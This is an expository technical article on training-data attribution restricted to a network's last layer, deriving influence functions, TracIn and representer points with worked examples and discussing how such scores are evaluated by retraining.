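# Tracing predictions to training data through a network's last layer

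## The two parts of a classifier and the question attribution asks

Training-data attribution is the study of how a machine learning model's predictions depend on the examples in its training set. An attribution method takes a trained model and one of its predictions, and scores each training example by its effect on that prediction. Engineers use these scores to find wrong labels and to work out why a model made a particular mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians developed tools to find which data points had pulled a fitted regression line towards them. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied these tools to neural networks.

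A modern network has millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and attribution that covers all of them takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore often use only the last layer's parameters and treat the lower layers as fixed. This is called last-layer attribution. It loses no accuracy for some networks but may lose a good deal for others, depending on how the lower layers' parameters were set.

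### From a photograph to class scores

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The encoder, which comprises every layer except the last, turns an input x into a list of numbers f(x), the feature vector. The head, which is the final linear layer, multiplies that vector by a matrix W:

logits = W f(x)

Each row of W belongs to one class. The logit of a class, its raw score, is the dot product of that row with the feature vector, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) split the classifier this way in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They note that the encoder can be arbitrarily deep, or it can return its input unchanged, f(x) = x, in which case the classifier is an ordinary linear model. Many heads also add a constant to each logit; appending a 1 to f(x) lets W include these constants.

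*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. A photograph of a chameleon, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, enters the network as about 150,000 numbers. The encoder's layers turn it into progressively coarser grids, the last of which has 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 values at each. Averaging over the 49 positions gives the 2,048 numbers that make up f(x). The head has 1,000 rows of 2,048 weights, a little over two million in all, and produces 1,000 logits. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. If the correct label, "African chameleon",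 has a probability of 0.90, the loss is about 0.105.

Two photographs with the same feature vector get the same logits, however different they look. Once f is given, the rest of the classifier is logistic regression with 1,000 classes, which statisticians understand well.

### What removing an example would change

Attribution starts from a counterfactual: what would the prediction be without this training example? The literal way to find out is to delete the example, train again and compare. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define the leave-one-out effect of a training example on a test example as

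(test loss after training without the example) − (test loss after training on everything).

If leaving out one training photograph lowers the probability of "African chameleon" from 0.90 to 0.88, the test loss rises from 0.105 to 0.128. The effect is about +0.02, so the photograph had been helping.

A proponent is a training example with a positive score, so its presence lowers the test loss or raises the logit of the class in question. An opponent has a negative score and the opposite effect. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) computed such scores for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The strongest opponents of one chameleon photograph included an agama, which is a related lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit.

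Results are easy to misread because papers use different sign conventions. Koh and Liang define influence on the loss as the change in test loss when a training example gets slightly more weight, so a positive number marks a harmful example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025), a recent review, reads the sign in the same way. Negating both scores makes positive mean helpful, as is conventional. A subtler mismatch arises when a method explains a logit instead of a loss, as representer points do, because interpreting the score then requires knowing which class the logit belongs to. The two kinds of score agree for a correctly classified image but, as Garima and colleagues point out, disagree for a misclassified one, where a training example that raises the logit of the wrongly predicted class supports the prediction but also raises the loss on the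 true label.

Self-influence is the score of a training example on its own loss. It tends to be high for unusual examples, such as a dog labelled "fish". The other dogs in the training set all train the network to answer "dog", so only the mislabelled example trains it to answer "fish". A closely related quantity, the memorization score, is how much the chance of classifying a training example correctly rises when that example is in the training set. As Hammoudeh and Lowd recount, Feldman and Zhang estimated it by training many networks on random 70 per cent samples of the data and comparing the networks trained with the example to those trained without it.

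Retraining the network without each ImageNet photograph in turn would take 1.28 million extra training runs, and one run per photograph would still not be enough. Two networks trained on identical data differ because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and the effect of one deletion is easily lost in this variation. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that measuring one example's effect to within σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Garima and colleagues object to the idea of measuring an example's effect by deleting it. If the training set holds two near-identical copies of a picture, deleting either one changes almost nothing, so both score close to zero even though together they may matter a great deal.

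Estimates that avoid retraining draw on two objects from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of the loss on one example gives the rate at which that loss rises as each parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so when a training example and a test example have gradients that point in similar directions, a step on the training example also lowers the test loss. The Hessian is the square table of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Deleting an example moves the parameters much further along flat directions than along sharply curved ones, where the remaining examples keep them roughly in place. Influence functions use both gradients and the Hessian. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, uses only gradients, taken at several points during training.

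### One calculation, three situations

The calculation on the head takes the same form however the encoder was trained, but its meaning depends on that training. Papers often conflate three situations that need to be kept apart.

In ordinary training, each photograph changes the encoder's parameters as well as the head's. If we removed the agama from ImageNet and trained ResNet-50 afresh, the new encoder would give the chameleon a slightly different feature vector, and the new head would weigh that vector slightly differently. An attribution computed over all parameters estimates the sum of these changes, though the estimate may be poor.

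In transfer learning, by contrast, an engineer takes an encoder that somebody else has trained, freezes it, and trains only a new head. Koh and Liang did this with Inception v3, another image network, on a task of telling dogs from fish with 900 training images of each. They note that the procedure is equivalent to logistic regression on the encoder's features. Deleting one of the 1,800 images from the head's training set cannot alter the encoder, so treating the encoder as fixed is exactly right. An influence function still gives only a first-order estimate of the deletion's effect, but that error doesn't come from the choice of layer. The counterfactual, though, covers only the image's removal from the head's training set. Koh and Liang drew their dogs and fish from ImageNet and used standard pretrained weights for the encoder, which normally come from training on ImageNet too. Some of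 the 1,800 images had probably already helped to shape the encoder, and no calculation on the head can reveal that.

In the remaining case, holding the encoder fixed is an approximation, because the whole network learned from the data but the analyst looks only at the head. Garima and colleagues did this when they compared TracIn with influence functions on a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The Hessian of the whole network required too much computation, so they used the last layer's parameters, "essentially considering the layers below the last as frozen", and remarked that this mimics Koh and Liang's set-up. The algebra is the same, but Koh and Liang's encoder was frozen while the head learned, whereas the ResNet-56 encoder had learned from the images under study. The score therefore omits any effect those images had on the prediction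 through the encoder. Representer points involve the same approximation when applied to a fully trained network; Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the lower layers as a "fixed feature extractor" that the analysis leaves out. The method usually requires training the head a little longer afterwards, but the lower layers are still left out.

A reader cannot always tell which situation a published score belongs to. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, observe that the restriction to the last layer is "often implicit in the implementations of larger neural networks". They limit their criticism of the last layer to models trained as a whole to produce a classification score, and say that this criticism may not hold where only the last layer is fine-tuned.

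### How to check an attribution score

The most direct check is to carry out some of the deletions and retrain. Koh and Liang did this with a logistic regression trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They chose the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, retrained the model without each image in turn, and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted one. This check works well for a linear model because training always arrives at the same solution. It is harder for deep networks because deleting one example changes the loss very little, and random variation between training runs can obscure that change.

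Deleting more examples at once makes the signal larger. The deletion test in Yeh and colleagues' 2022 paper removes the k strongest proponents of a test example, retrains the model several times, and records the average change in its output for the correct class, called DEL+. If the method has found real proponents, DEL+ should be strongly negative. Removing the k strongest opponents gives DEL−, which should be positive. Averaging over several values of k yields one number for each. The test suits practical use, because fixing a bad prediction often means changing more than one training example, and duplicates distort its results less. But it covers only the two ends of the ranking. Extending it also takes a lot of computation, because each new test example and each new attribution method requires its own round of retraining.

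Retraining on random subsets avoids that last difficulty. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, showed that a simple linear function of which examples are in the training subset can predict a deep network's output on a given input. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), turns this into a test for any attribution method:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, commonly half of it each time, and train one or more models on each.
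2. For a given test example, add up the attribution scores of the training examples in each subset. The sum is the method's prediction of how strongly a model trained on that subset will support the output in question.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between these sums and the real outputs, that is, the correlation between their ranks. Average the result over many test examples.

A score of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in exactly the right order, and a score near 0 means that its order is almost unrelated to the right one. The same retrained models are used for every test example and every method. They can also reveal the effect of duplicated training examples, because each subset leaves out half the data, so both copies are missing from about a quarter of the subsets.

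LDS values from different papers are not directly comparable. The software library *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets with several random seeds for each, and reports that adding seeds raised the measured scores of several existing methods. The scores rose because the target became less noisy, not because the attributions improved. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for this noise. The fraction of data kept seems to matter less, since in *TRAK* scores measured on 50 per cent and 75 per cent subsets were highly correlated across test examples.

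LDS compares ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. It also evaluates sums of individual scores, so it can't give a method credit for detecting that two examples matter only in combination. In one comparison in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), a model's direct predictions of the retraining outcomes had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the true outcomes. When the same model was reduced to one score per example and those scores were added up, its LDS was only 0.386.

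All of these tests of last-layer attribution depend on what the experimenter retrains. If the encoder and head were originally trained together, the experimenter has to retrain both, because retraining only the head would test the method under its own assumption that the encoder stays fixed.

Sometimes nobody can retrain from the start, for instance because an outside analyst has only the finished model. For this case, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose training further from the final parameters, once with the example and once without, and averaging the difference in output over several random orderings of the data. They state explicitly that this measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, whereas retraining measures what the example contributed to the model. Koh and Liang's check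 on a small convolutional network was already close to this, since they restarted from the trained parameters after each deletion rather than from random ones.

The tests that need the least computation involve no retraining. In the most common one, the experimenter corrupts some labels, trains a model on the result, ranks the training examples by self-influence and counts how many corrupted ones appear near the top. Garima and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels, each to the wrong class that a model trained on clean data scored highest, which makes the errors plausible and harder to spot. Finding wrong labels is useful, but Wei and colleagues class the test as a proxy task, and Yeh and colleagues in 2022 preferred deletion because it corresponds more directly to what influence means. The objection seems right, because self-influence concerns an example's effect on itself, so a method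 could find every wrong label and still be mistaken about which photographs made the network recognise the chameleon.

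## Influence functions and gradient tracing computed on the last layer

Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The method gives one training example slightly more weight, computes how fast the trained parameters change, and extrapolates to the weight that deletes the example. TracIn adds up how much the training steps on an example lowered the test loss, rather than estimating the effect of deleting it. Both methods work with any set of parameters, but they are much simpler when applied only to the last layer's.

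### From a reweighted loss to an influence score

Let z be a training example with its label, θ the parameters and L(z, θ) the loss on z. Training on n examples looks for the θ that minimises the average loss

R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ),

to which many training recipes add a penalty on the size of the parameters. Koh and Liang add a further term, ε L(z, θ), and work out how the minimiser θ̂ moves as ε departs from zero. Setting ε to −1/n cancels the term for z, which amounts to deleting it. The derivation has five steps:

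1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new minimiser satisfies ∇R + ε∇L(z) = 0.
2. For small ε the new minimiser lies a short step Δ from θ̂. Expanding both gradients around θ̂ gives ∇R(θ̂) + ε∇L(z, θ̂) + (H + ε∇²L(z, θ̂))Δ ≈ 0, where H is the Hessian of R at θ̂.
3. The term ∇R(θ̂) is zero because θ̂ was already a minimum. The term ε∇²L Δ multiplies two small quantities, so it drops out. This leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇L(z, θ̂).
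4. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the movement of the parameters, Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The loss on a test example z′ changes by approximately ∇L(z′, θ̂) · Δ. With ε = −1/n, deleting z therefore changes the test loss by about

(1/n) ∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive value marks a proponent. Koh and Liang's definition omits the factor 1/n and has a minus sign in front, so a proponent has a negative value under their convention. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, still takes the leave-one-out effect as their target.

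The inverse Hessian divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, so deleting a training example moves the parameters furthest in directions where the loss is flat.

The derivation assumes that the training loss is twice differentiable, that training has reached its minimum, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Deep networks violate the last assumption because their Hessians are not invertible, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out, so the formula is undefined for a whole network unless it is modified. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) follows the usual practice of replacing the Hessian, H, with its Gauss–Newton approximation and evaluating everything at the final parameters, whether or not training has converged. The head alone comes much closer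 to meeting the assumptions.

### The head's gradient and Hessian

Restricting the calculation to the last layer means replacing θ with W and treating every feature vector as fixed. For each example, f is the feature vector, p is the vector of class probabilities, and y is the one-hot label, which is 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere.

The loss is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, minus the logit of the labelled class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − yₖ. That logit is the dot product of row k of W with f, so its derivative with respect to the j-th weight in the row is fⱼ. The chain rule multiplies the two derivatives, and the whole gradient is

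∇L = (p − y) fᵀ = e fᵀ,

where e = p − y is the error vector. Rychlik (2019), in *A Proof of Convergence of Multi-Class Logistic Regression Network*, derives the same expression for a softmax layer on any fixed inputs. The product e fᵀ is an outer product, a table whose entry in row k and column j is eₖ times fⱼ. For ResNet-50 it has 2,048,000 entries, but only 1,000 errors and 2,048 features go into it.

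Suppose the network gives the chameleon photograph a probability of 0.90 for "African chameleon" and 0.10 for "agama". The error vector is −0.10 at chameleon, +0.10 at agama and zero elsewhere. The errors always sum to zero, because probabilities and one-hot labels both sum to one. A gradient step on this photograph adds a small multiple of f to the chameleon row of W and subtracts the same amount from the agama row.

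Differentiating again gives the Hessian. A change in the logit of class l alters pₖ at the rate pₖ(1 − pₖ) if k and l are the same class and −pₖpₗ if they are not. These rates are the entries of the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and averaging over the training set gives

H = (1/n) Σ (diag(pᵢ) − pᵢpᵢᵀ) ⊗ fᵢfᵢᵀ.

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces each entry of the left-hand matrix with that entry times the whole right-hand matrix. The appendix of *DyKAF* (2025), a paper about an optimiser, gives this derivation entry by entry. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), a study of curvature in deep networks, derives the same matrix for logistic regression. The matrix does not depend directly on the labels, so relabelling a training image while holding W fixed would change that image's gradient but not the curvature. Because the logits are linear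 in W, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the Hessian here, whereas for a whole network it omits some terms.

The inverse of a single Kronecker product A ⊗ B is A⁻¹ ⊗ B⁻¹, but a sum of such products has no similar shortcut. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) approximates the Hessian of ResNet-50's classification layer by one Kronecker product, so that inverting it only requires inverting two square matrices, one with a row for each class and the other with a row for each feature.

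### Convexity and the L2 penalty

Once the features are fixed, the head's loss is convex, meaning that it curves downwards in no direction. Rychlik's proof amounts to a statement about variance. Take any change U to the weights. It changes the logits of one example by g = U f, and the second derivative of that example's loss along U is

Σ pₖgₖ² − (Σ pₖgₖ)²,

which is the variance of the entries of g when each class counts in proportion to its probability. A variance is never negative, and neither is an average of variances over the training set. The argument fails as soon as the encoder's parameters may move too, because the logits are then no longer linear in the parameters, and the extra second-derivative terms can have either sign.

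A convex loss can still have flat directions, where the variance is zero, and even one of them leaves H without an inverse. The head always has flat directions, because adding the same vector to every row of W raises all of an example's logits equally and changes no probability. With 2,048 features, there are at least 2,048 independent directions of this kind. These do little harm, since the errors sum to zero and no example's gradient points along them. Others arise when the training features don't span the feature space. For example, 1,800 images cannot span 2,048 dimensions. The loss may also have no minimum. If some W classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up keeps lowering the loss, so Rychlik's convergence result requires that a minimum exists.

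An L2 penalty, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights, adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the Hessian H becomes H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. Every direction then has curvature of at least λ, so the new Hessian has an inverse and the penalised loss has exactly one minimiser.

Rychlik objects to adding the penalty merely for numerical stability, because training then converges to different weights. For attribution, the objection does not apply if the engineer trained the head with the penalty, since H + λI is then the true Hessian and the score estimates what retraining that head would do. It does apply to damping, where an analyst adds λ only when inverting the matrix, because the score then describes the neighbourhood of a penalised head that nobody trained.

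The size of λ can matter a lot when a network fits its training images confidently. With two plausible classes, the curvature of an example's loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.09 when p is 0.90 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. A confident network therefore has a nearly flat head loss, and λ may outweigh H in most directions. When λ is much larger than H, (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, and the influence score reduces to a dot product of two gradients, divided by λn. TracIn computes the same dot product at a single checkpoint, up to a constant.

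Holding the encoder fixed removes one well-known source of error. Hammoudeh and Lowd recount an analysis by Bae and colleagues, who found that influence functions on deep networks resemble further training from the final parameters more than retraining from scratch. With a penalised head on a fixed encoder, both procedures end at the same minimum. The errors from first-order extrapolation and incomplete convergence remain. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the final layer of a trained network has seldom reached a stationary point. Incomplete convergence may affect the ranking of training examples less than the size of their estimated influence, since Koh and Liang show that, near a minimum, it shifts the estimated parameter change by roughly the same amount for every example.

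The influence estimate is very accurate under favourable conditions. Koh and Liang tested it on a ten-class logistic regression on MNIST, which is a head whose features are the raw pixels, with 7,840 parameters and an L2 penalty. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched those they measured by retraining.

### Following one gradient step

TracIn starts from the course of training and makes no use of a minimum. Suppose that step t of gradient descent uses the single example z with learning rate η:

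θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(z, θₜ).

To first order, the loss on a test example z′ changes by its gradient times the movement of the parameters, so the step lowers the test loss by about

η ∇L(z′, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).

The score of z is the sum of this quantity over all the steps that used z. With exact drops in loss instead of first-order estimates, the scores of all training examples would sum to the total fall in test loss over training, because each step uses exactly one example. Real training averages the gradients of a batch of b examples, so each example gets its own dot product divided by b. On a small network for MNIST digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the first-order estimates and the actual changes in loss at each step.

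Replaying every step would take too much storage and computation. The practical version uses the copies of the parameters that engineers save at intervals, known as checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ),

where t now runs over the checkpoints. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between one checkpoint and the next. It no longer depends on the order in which the examples happened to arrive, which is an improvement in one respect. As Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, the step-by-step version can give two identical training images scores that differ by several orders of magnitude, because the images entered training at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them the same score.

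The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but it doesn't require convexity or convergence. Momentum changes how the parameters are updated, as does an optimiser such as Adam that rescales each parameter's step, and an accurate derivation would have to account for these changes.

### The dot product of two head gradients

On the last layer, the training example contributes the gradient e fᵀ and the test example e′ f′ᵀ. Their dot product is the sum of eₖ fⱼ e′ₖ f′ⱼ over every class k and every feature j, and this sum splits into two:

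(e fᵀ) · (e′ f′ᵀ) = (e · e′)(f · f′).

For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the right-hand side takes 1,000 + 2,048 + 1 = 3,049 multiplications. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry takes 2,048,000. Garima and colleagues use this factorisation, which holds for any fully connected layer, and last-layer TracIn becomes

Σₜ ηₜ (eₜ · e′ₜ)(fₜ · f′ₜ).

The error product is easy to work out by hand. Take the chameleon as the test image, with errors of −0.10 at chameleon and +0.10 at agama, and compare three training images:

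| Training image | Error at chameleon | Error at agama | Error product with the test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, given probability 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.08 |
| Chameleon, given probability 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.002 |
| Agama, given probability 0.70 | +0.30 | −0.30 | −0.06 |

If all three had equally similar features, the uncertain chameleon would count forty times as much as the confident one, and the agama would be an opponent.

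When a training image and a test image have the same label, both errors at that class are negative and all the others are positive or zero, so the error product is always positive. ResNet-50's features are averages of values that have passed through a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature product is never negative. Last-layer TracIn on such a network therefore cannot mark any training image with the test image's label as an opponent, at any checkpoint.

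Koh and Liang showed the drawback of such a rule in a simpler setting. They trained a logistic regression to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart. The features were pixel values, which are also never negative. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared to help a test 7 and every 1 appeared to harm it. When they included it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

The same effect appears in their experiment with dogs and fish. Some of the training images that most helped the frozen Inception network to recognise a particular fish were dogs. With two classes and features that are never negative, as Inception's are, a plain dot product of gradients could not have counted a dog as helpful for recognising a fish. Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to compare feature vectors after allowing for how the rest of the training set varies, so two vectors with large entries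 in the same common features may still be opposed in the features that distinguish them. A gradient dot product treats all 2,048 features alike. This adjustment is an advantage of last-layer influence functions over last-layer TracIn, provided that λ is small enough to preserve its effect.

### Loss, similarity, loss

In 2022, Yeh and colleagues wrote influence functions, TracIn and representer points in a common form:

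score = (training loss term) × (similarity term) × (test loss term).

The loss terms are the derivatives of each example's loss with respect to its logits. The similarity term measures how much a change made to adjust one example's logits also moves the other's.

| Method, on the last layer | Training loss term | Similarity term | Test loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | error vector e | f and f′, compared through the inverse Hessian | error vector e′ |
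| TracIn, at one checkpoint | error vector e | f · f′ | error vector e′ |
| Representer points | error for the class in question, scaled by the penalty | f · f′ | 1 |

Representer points have no test loss term because they explain a logit rather than a loss. In the influence function, the similarity term is generally a matrix with an entry for every pair of classes, because the inverse Hessian can link a training error on one class, such as "agama", to a test error on another, such as "chameleon".

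The training loss term has a large effect on the rankings. As training goes on, the network fits most images confidently and their errors shrink towards zero, so their scores shrink too, while mislabelled and ambiguous images keep large errors. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. Gradient sizes can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, so a badly fitted image may rank near the top for test images it has little to do with. Garima and colleagues had this problem when they applied TracIn to the last layer of a text classifier, and they filtered misclassified training examples out of the list of opponents to see a clearer pattern.

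Whether a score near zero is a mistake depends on how the encoder was trained. Suppose an engineer trains only the head, on a frozen encoder, and one example's error is exactly zero at the minimum. Removing the example doesn't change the sum of gradients, so the same W is still the minimum and a score of zero is correct. If the encoder was also trained on the example, the example may have strongly shaped the features early in training, and its error may be small now for that reason. A score computed from the final errors misses this earlier influence.

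One remedy is to keep only the directions of the gradients, as Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). On the last layer, the length of e fᵀ is the length of e times the length of f, so the rescaled score is the cosine of the angle between the two error vectors times the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors. The score then no longer favors chameleons the network is uncertain about over those it classifies confidently. In an experiment with one network trained jointly on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, dividing by the size of the loss derivative alone did even better, with a mean area under the precision–recall curve of 0.998, where 1 is perfect. The rescaled scores no longer estimate a change in loss, so they can rank training examples but can't predict the effect of deleting them.

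The similarity term has a different limitation. At a given checkpoint, the head's score depends on an image only through its label and final feature vector, since the features determine the probabilities. If the encoder has learned to ignore backgrounds, two training images of chameleons that differ only in background get identical scores for every test image. But they may have affected the encoder's earlier layers quite differently, because the backgrounds were still present there.

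### What the checkpoints add

TracIn's sum over checkpoints recovers some of this history. Both the errors and the features in the formula carry the index t, because at an early checkpoint the encoder gives the same photograph a different feature vector and the head gives its label a lower probability. An image that the network fits perfectly at the end may have had an error of 0.8 at an early checkpoint. TracIn's score includes that error, while an influence function evaluated only at the final parameters omits it. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) criticises influence functions on these grounds and adds that they cannot separate an example's effect early in training from its effect later.

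Garima and colleagues found that the choice of checkpoint matters even when the gradients come from the last layer alone. In their test with deliberately wrong CIFAR-10 labels, they ranked the training images separately at the 30th, 150th and 270th checkpoints and counted the mislabelled ones in the top tenth of each ranking. They found more mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks with the 150th. They attribute this to the network learning to recognise different classes at different times.

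Late checkpoints add little because the gradients are tiny once training has converged. Garima and colleagues warn that a score from the final model alone may be noisy. On MNIST, using all the network's layers, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version of TracIn than scores from the last checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily and avoiding the very start of training, when it fluctuates.

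Each term of last-layer TracIn treats the encoder as fixed at that term's checkpoint, no matter how many checkpoints an analyst uses. The features in the term reflect the combined effect of all the training images on the encoder up to that checkpoint, but the sum leaves out the part of each gradient step that changed the encoder.

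## Representer points: a prediction written as a sum over training examples

Representer points split a test logit into one share for each training example, and the shares add up to the logit exactly. Influence functions instead estimate how much a test loss changes when an example is removed, and TracIn estimates how much it changes when training takes a step on an example. Yeh and colleagues proved in 2018 that the representer split exists for any network that ends in a linear layer, as long as training penalises large weights in that layer. The shares take little computation, but readers easily mistake them for the effects of deleting examples, and the two can differ greatly even in a model with two weights.

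### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that training minimises

(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ) + λ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the head's squared weights. This penalty has no factor of ½ in front, unlike the (λ/2)‖W‖² that many papers use, so the same λ produces twice the curvature. A stationary point is any setting of the parameters at which the gradient of this objective is zero. At a stationary point, the logits of a test example with feature vector f′ satisfy

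W f′ = Σ αᵢ (fᵢ · f′), where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) gᵢ.

Here gᵢ is the derivative of training example i's loss with respect to its logits, so gᵢ and αᵢ both have one entry per class. The representer value of example i for a class is that class's entry of αᵢ times the dot product fᵢ · f′. The proof takes four steps:

1. The gradient with respect to W is zero, so (1/n) Σ ∂L(zᵢ)/∂W + 2λW = 0.
2. The logits of example i are W fᵢ, so by the chain rule ∂L(zᵢ)/∂W = gᵢfᵢᵀ.
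3. Solving for the weights gives W = −(1/(2λn)) Σ gᵢfᵢᵀ = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ.
4. Multiplying both sides by f′ turns each fᵢᵀ into the number fᵢ · f′, which is the result.

The result requires only that the derivative of the loss with respect to W be zero. It holds even if the loss is not convex, the stationary point is not the global minimum, or the encoder is still changing. Earlier representer theorems, from kernel methods, described the minimiser of a penalised loss over functions built from a fixed similarity measure. Nobody can expect to find the global minimum of a deep network's loss, so Yeh and colleagues needed a version that holds at any stationary point.

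The equality concerns W itself, so it holds for every test input, including photographs quite unlike the training set. But training must reach the stationary point accurately. If a gradient G remains, step 3 leaves an extra term G/(2λ) in the weights, which is 500G when λ = 0.001. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend finishing with a line search or with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature, and they note that only the head needs this extra training. If the head adds a constant to each logit and the penalty doesn't cover it, the shares add up to the logit minus that constant.

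For the usual softmax loss, gᵢ is the error vector p − y, so αᵢ = (y − p)/(2λn). A training photograph of a chameleon that gets a probability of 0.60 has an entry of +0.40/(2λn) for "African chameleon" and negative entries for the classes that share the remaining 0.40. ResNet-50's features are never negative, so a photograph labelled "African chameleon" can't be an opponent of that logit, and a photograph with any other label can't be a proponent. The sign of a representer value on such a network therefore depends only on the training label, and only its size can add information. With last-layer TracIn, a training image with the test image's label can't be an opponent either, but an image with another label can be a proponent if the network wrongly favours the same third class, such as "agama", on both images.

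### Three training points and two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how a share differs from an effect. Three training points, A, B and C, have two features each, and the model predicts a single number w · f. Training minimises half the summed squared error plus half the squared length of w:

½ Σ (w · fᵢ − yᵢ)² + ½‖w‖².

This matches the theorem with 2λn = 1, so each coefficient αᵢ is the residual, yᵢ − w · fᵢ. Setting the gradient to zero gives the equations 3w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 3w₂ = 0, whose solution is w = (0.75, −0.25). For a test point with features (1, 0), the prediction is 0.75.

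| Point | Features | Label | Coefficient α | Representer value | Influence estimate of removal | Actual effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.094 | −0.15 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.094 | −0.15 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

The representer values sum to 0.75, as they should by the theorem. B's value is zero because B shares no feature with the test point. Yet retraining without B lowers the prediction from 0.75 to 0.60, the same amount as retraining without A.

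B affects the test prediction through C. Its label of −1 pulls the second weight below zero, which lowers the model's output on C, whose label is 1. Training makes up some of the shortfall by raising the first weight, which alone determines the test prediction. Without B, the second weight rises to 0.2, that compensation is no longer needed, and the first weight falls to 0.6. The new representer values are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for C, which again add up exactly to the prediction, now 0.60. Removing B therefore raised A's share and lowered C's, although neither point changed.

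The representer value of B is its term in the sum with every coefficient held at its present value, so it can differ from the change in the prediction if B were removed and the model retrained. Removing B also changes the other coefficients, because each depends on an error that the whole training set helped to determine. A representer value can therefore overstate or understate the effect of removal. For example, A contributes 0.25, but removing it raises C's contribution from 0.50 to 0.60, which offsets part of the drop.

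The influence function captures this interaction through the inverse Hessian, which here is

(1/8) × [3, −1; −1, 3],

with the semicolon separating the rows. The off-diagonal entries of −1/8 link the two features, so B can affect a prediction that uses only the first. The estimates are too small in this example, because each point is a third of the data and a first-order extrapolation can't cover such a large deletion. For squared error the correction is known exactly: dividing each estimate by 1 − fᵢᵀH⁻¹fᵢ, which is 5/8 for A and B and 1/2 for C, gives the actual effects. But even uncorrected, the estimates rank the points correctly and put A and B level. The representer values put B last, with no effect at all.

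Removal effects don't have to add up to the prediction either. Here they total 0.55 in magnitude, against a prediction of 0.75, because when one point is removed, the others partly compensate for it. A user deciding which example to delete therefore needs different numbers from one who wants to know what makes up a logit.

### The penalty and the examples that keep recurring

The representer values also depend on λ, and not just through their overall scale. Replacing the penalty in the three-point model with (μ/2)‖w‖² and solving again for a test point at (1, 0) gives the following:

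| Penalty strength μ | Prediction | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | −2.32 | 0 | 3.55 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0 | 0.085 |

With a weak penalty, A turns from a proponent into an opponent, even though it has the same features as the test point and a label of 1. The model now overshoots A's label, so A's share lowers the prediction. The shares of A and C are also much larger in magnitude than the prediction they add up to. The formula divides small errors by a small λ, which produces large terms that mostly cancel, leaving the logit.

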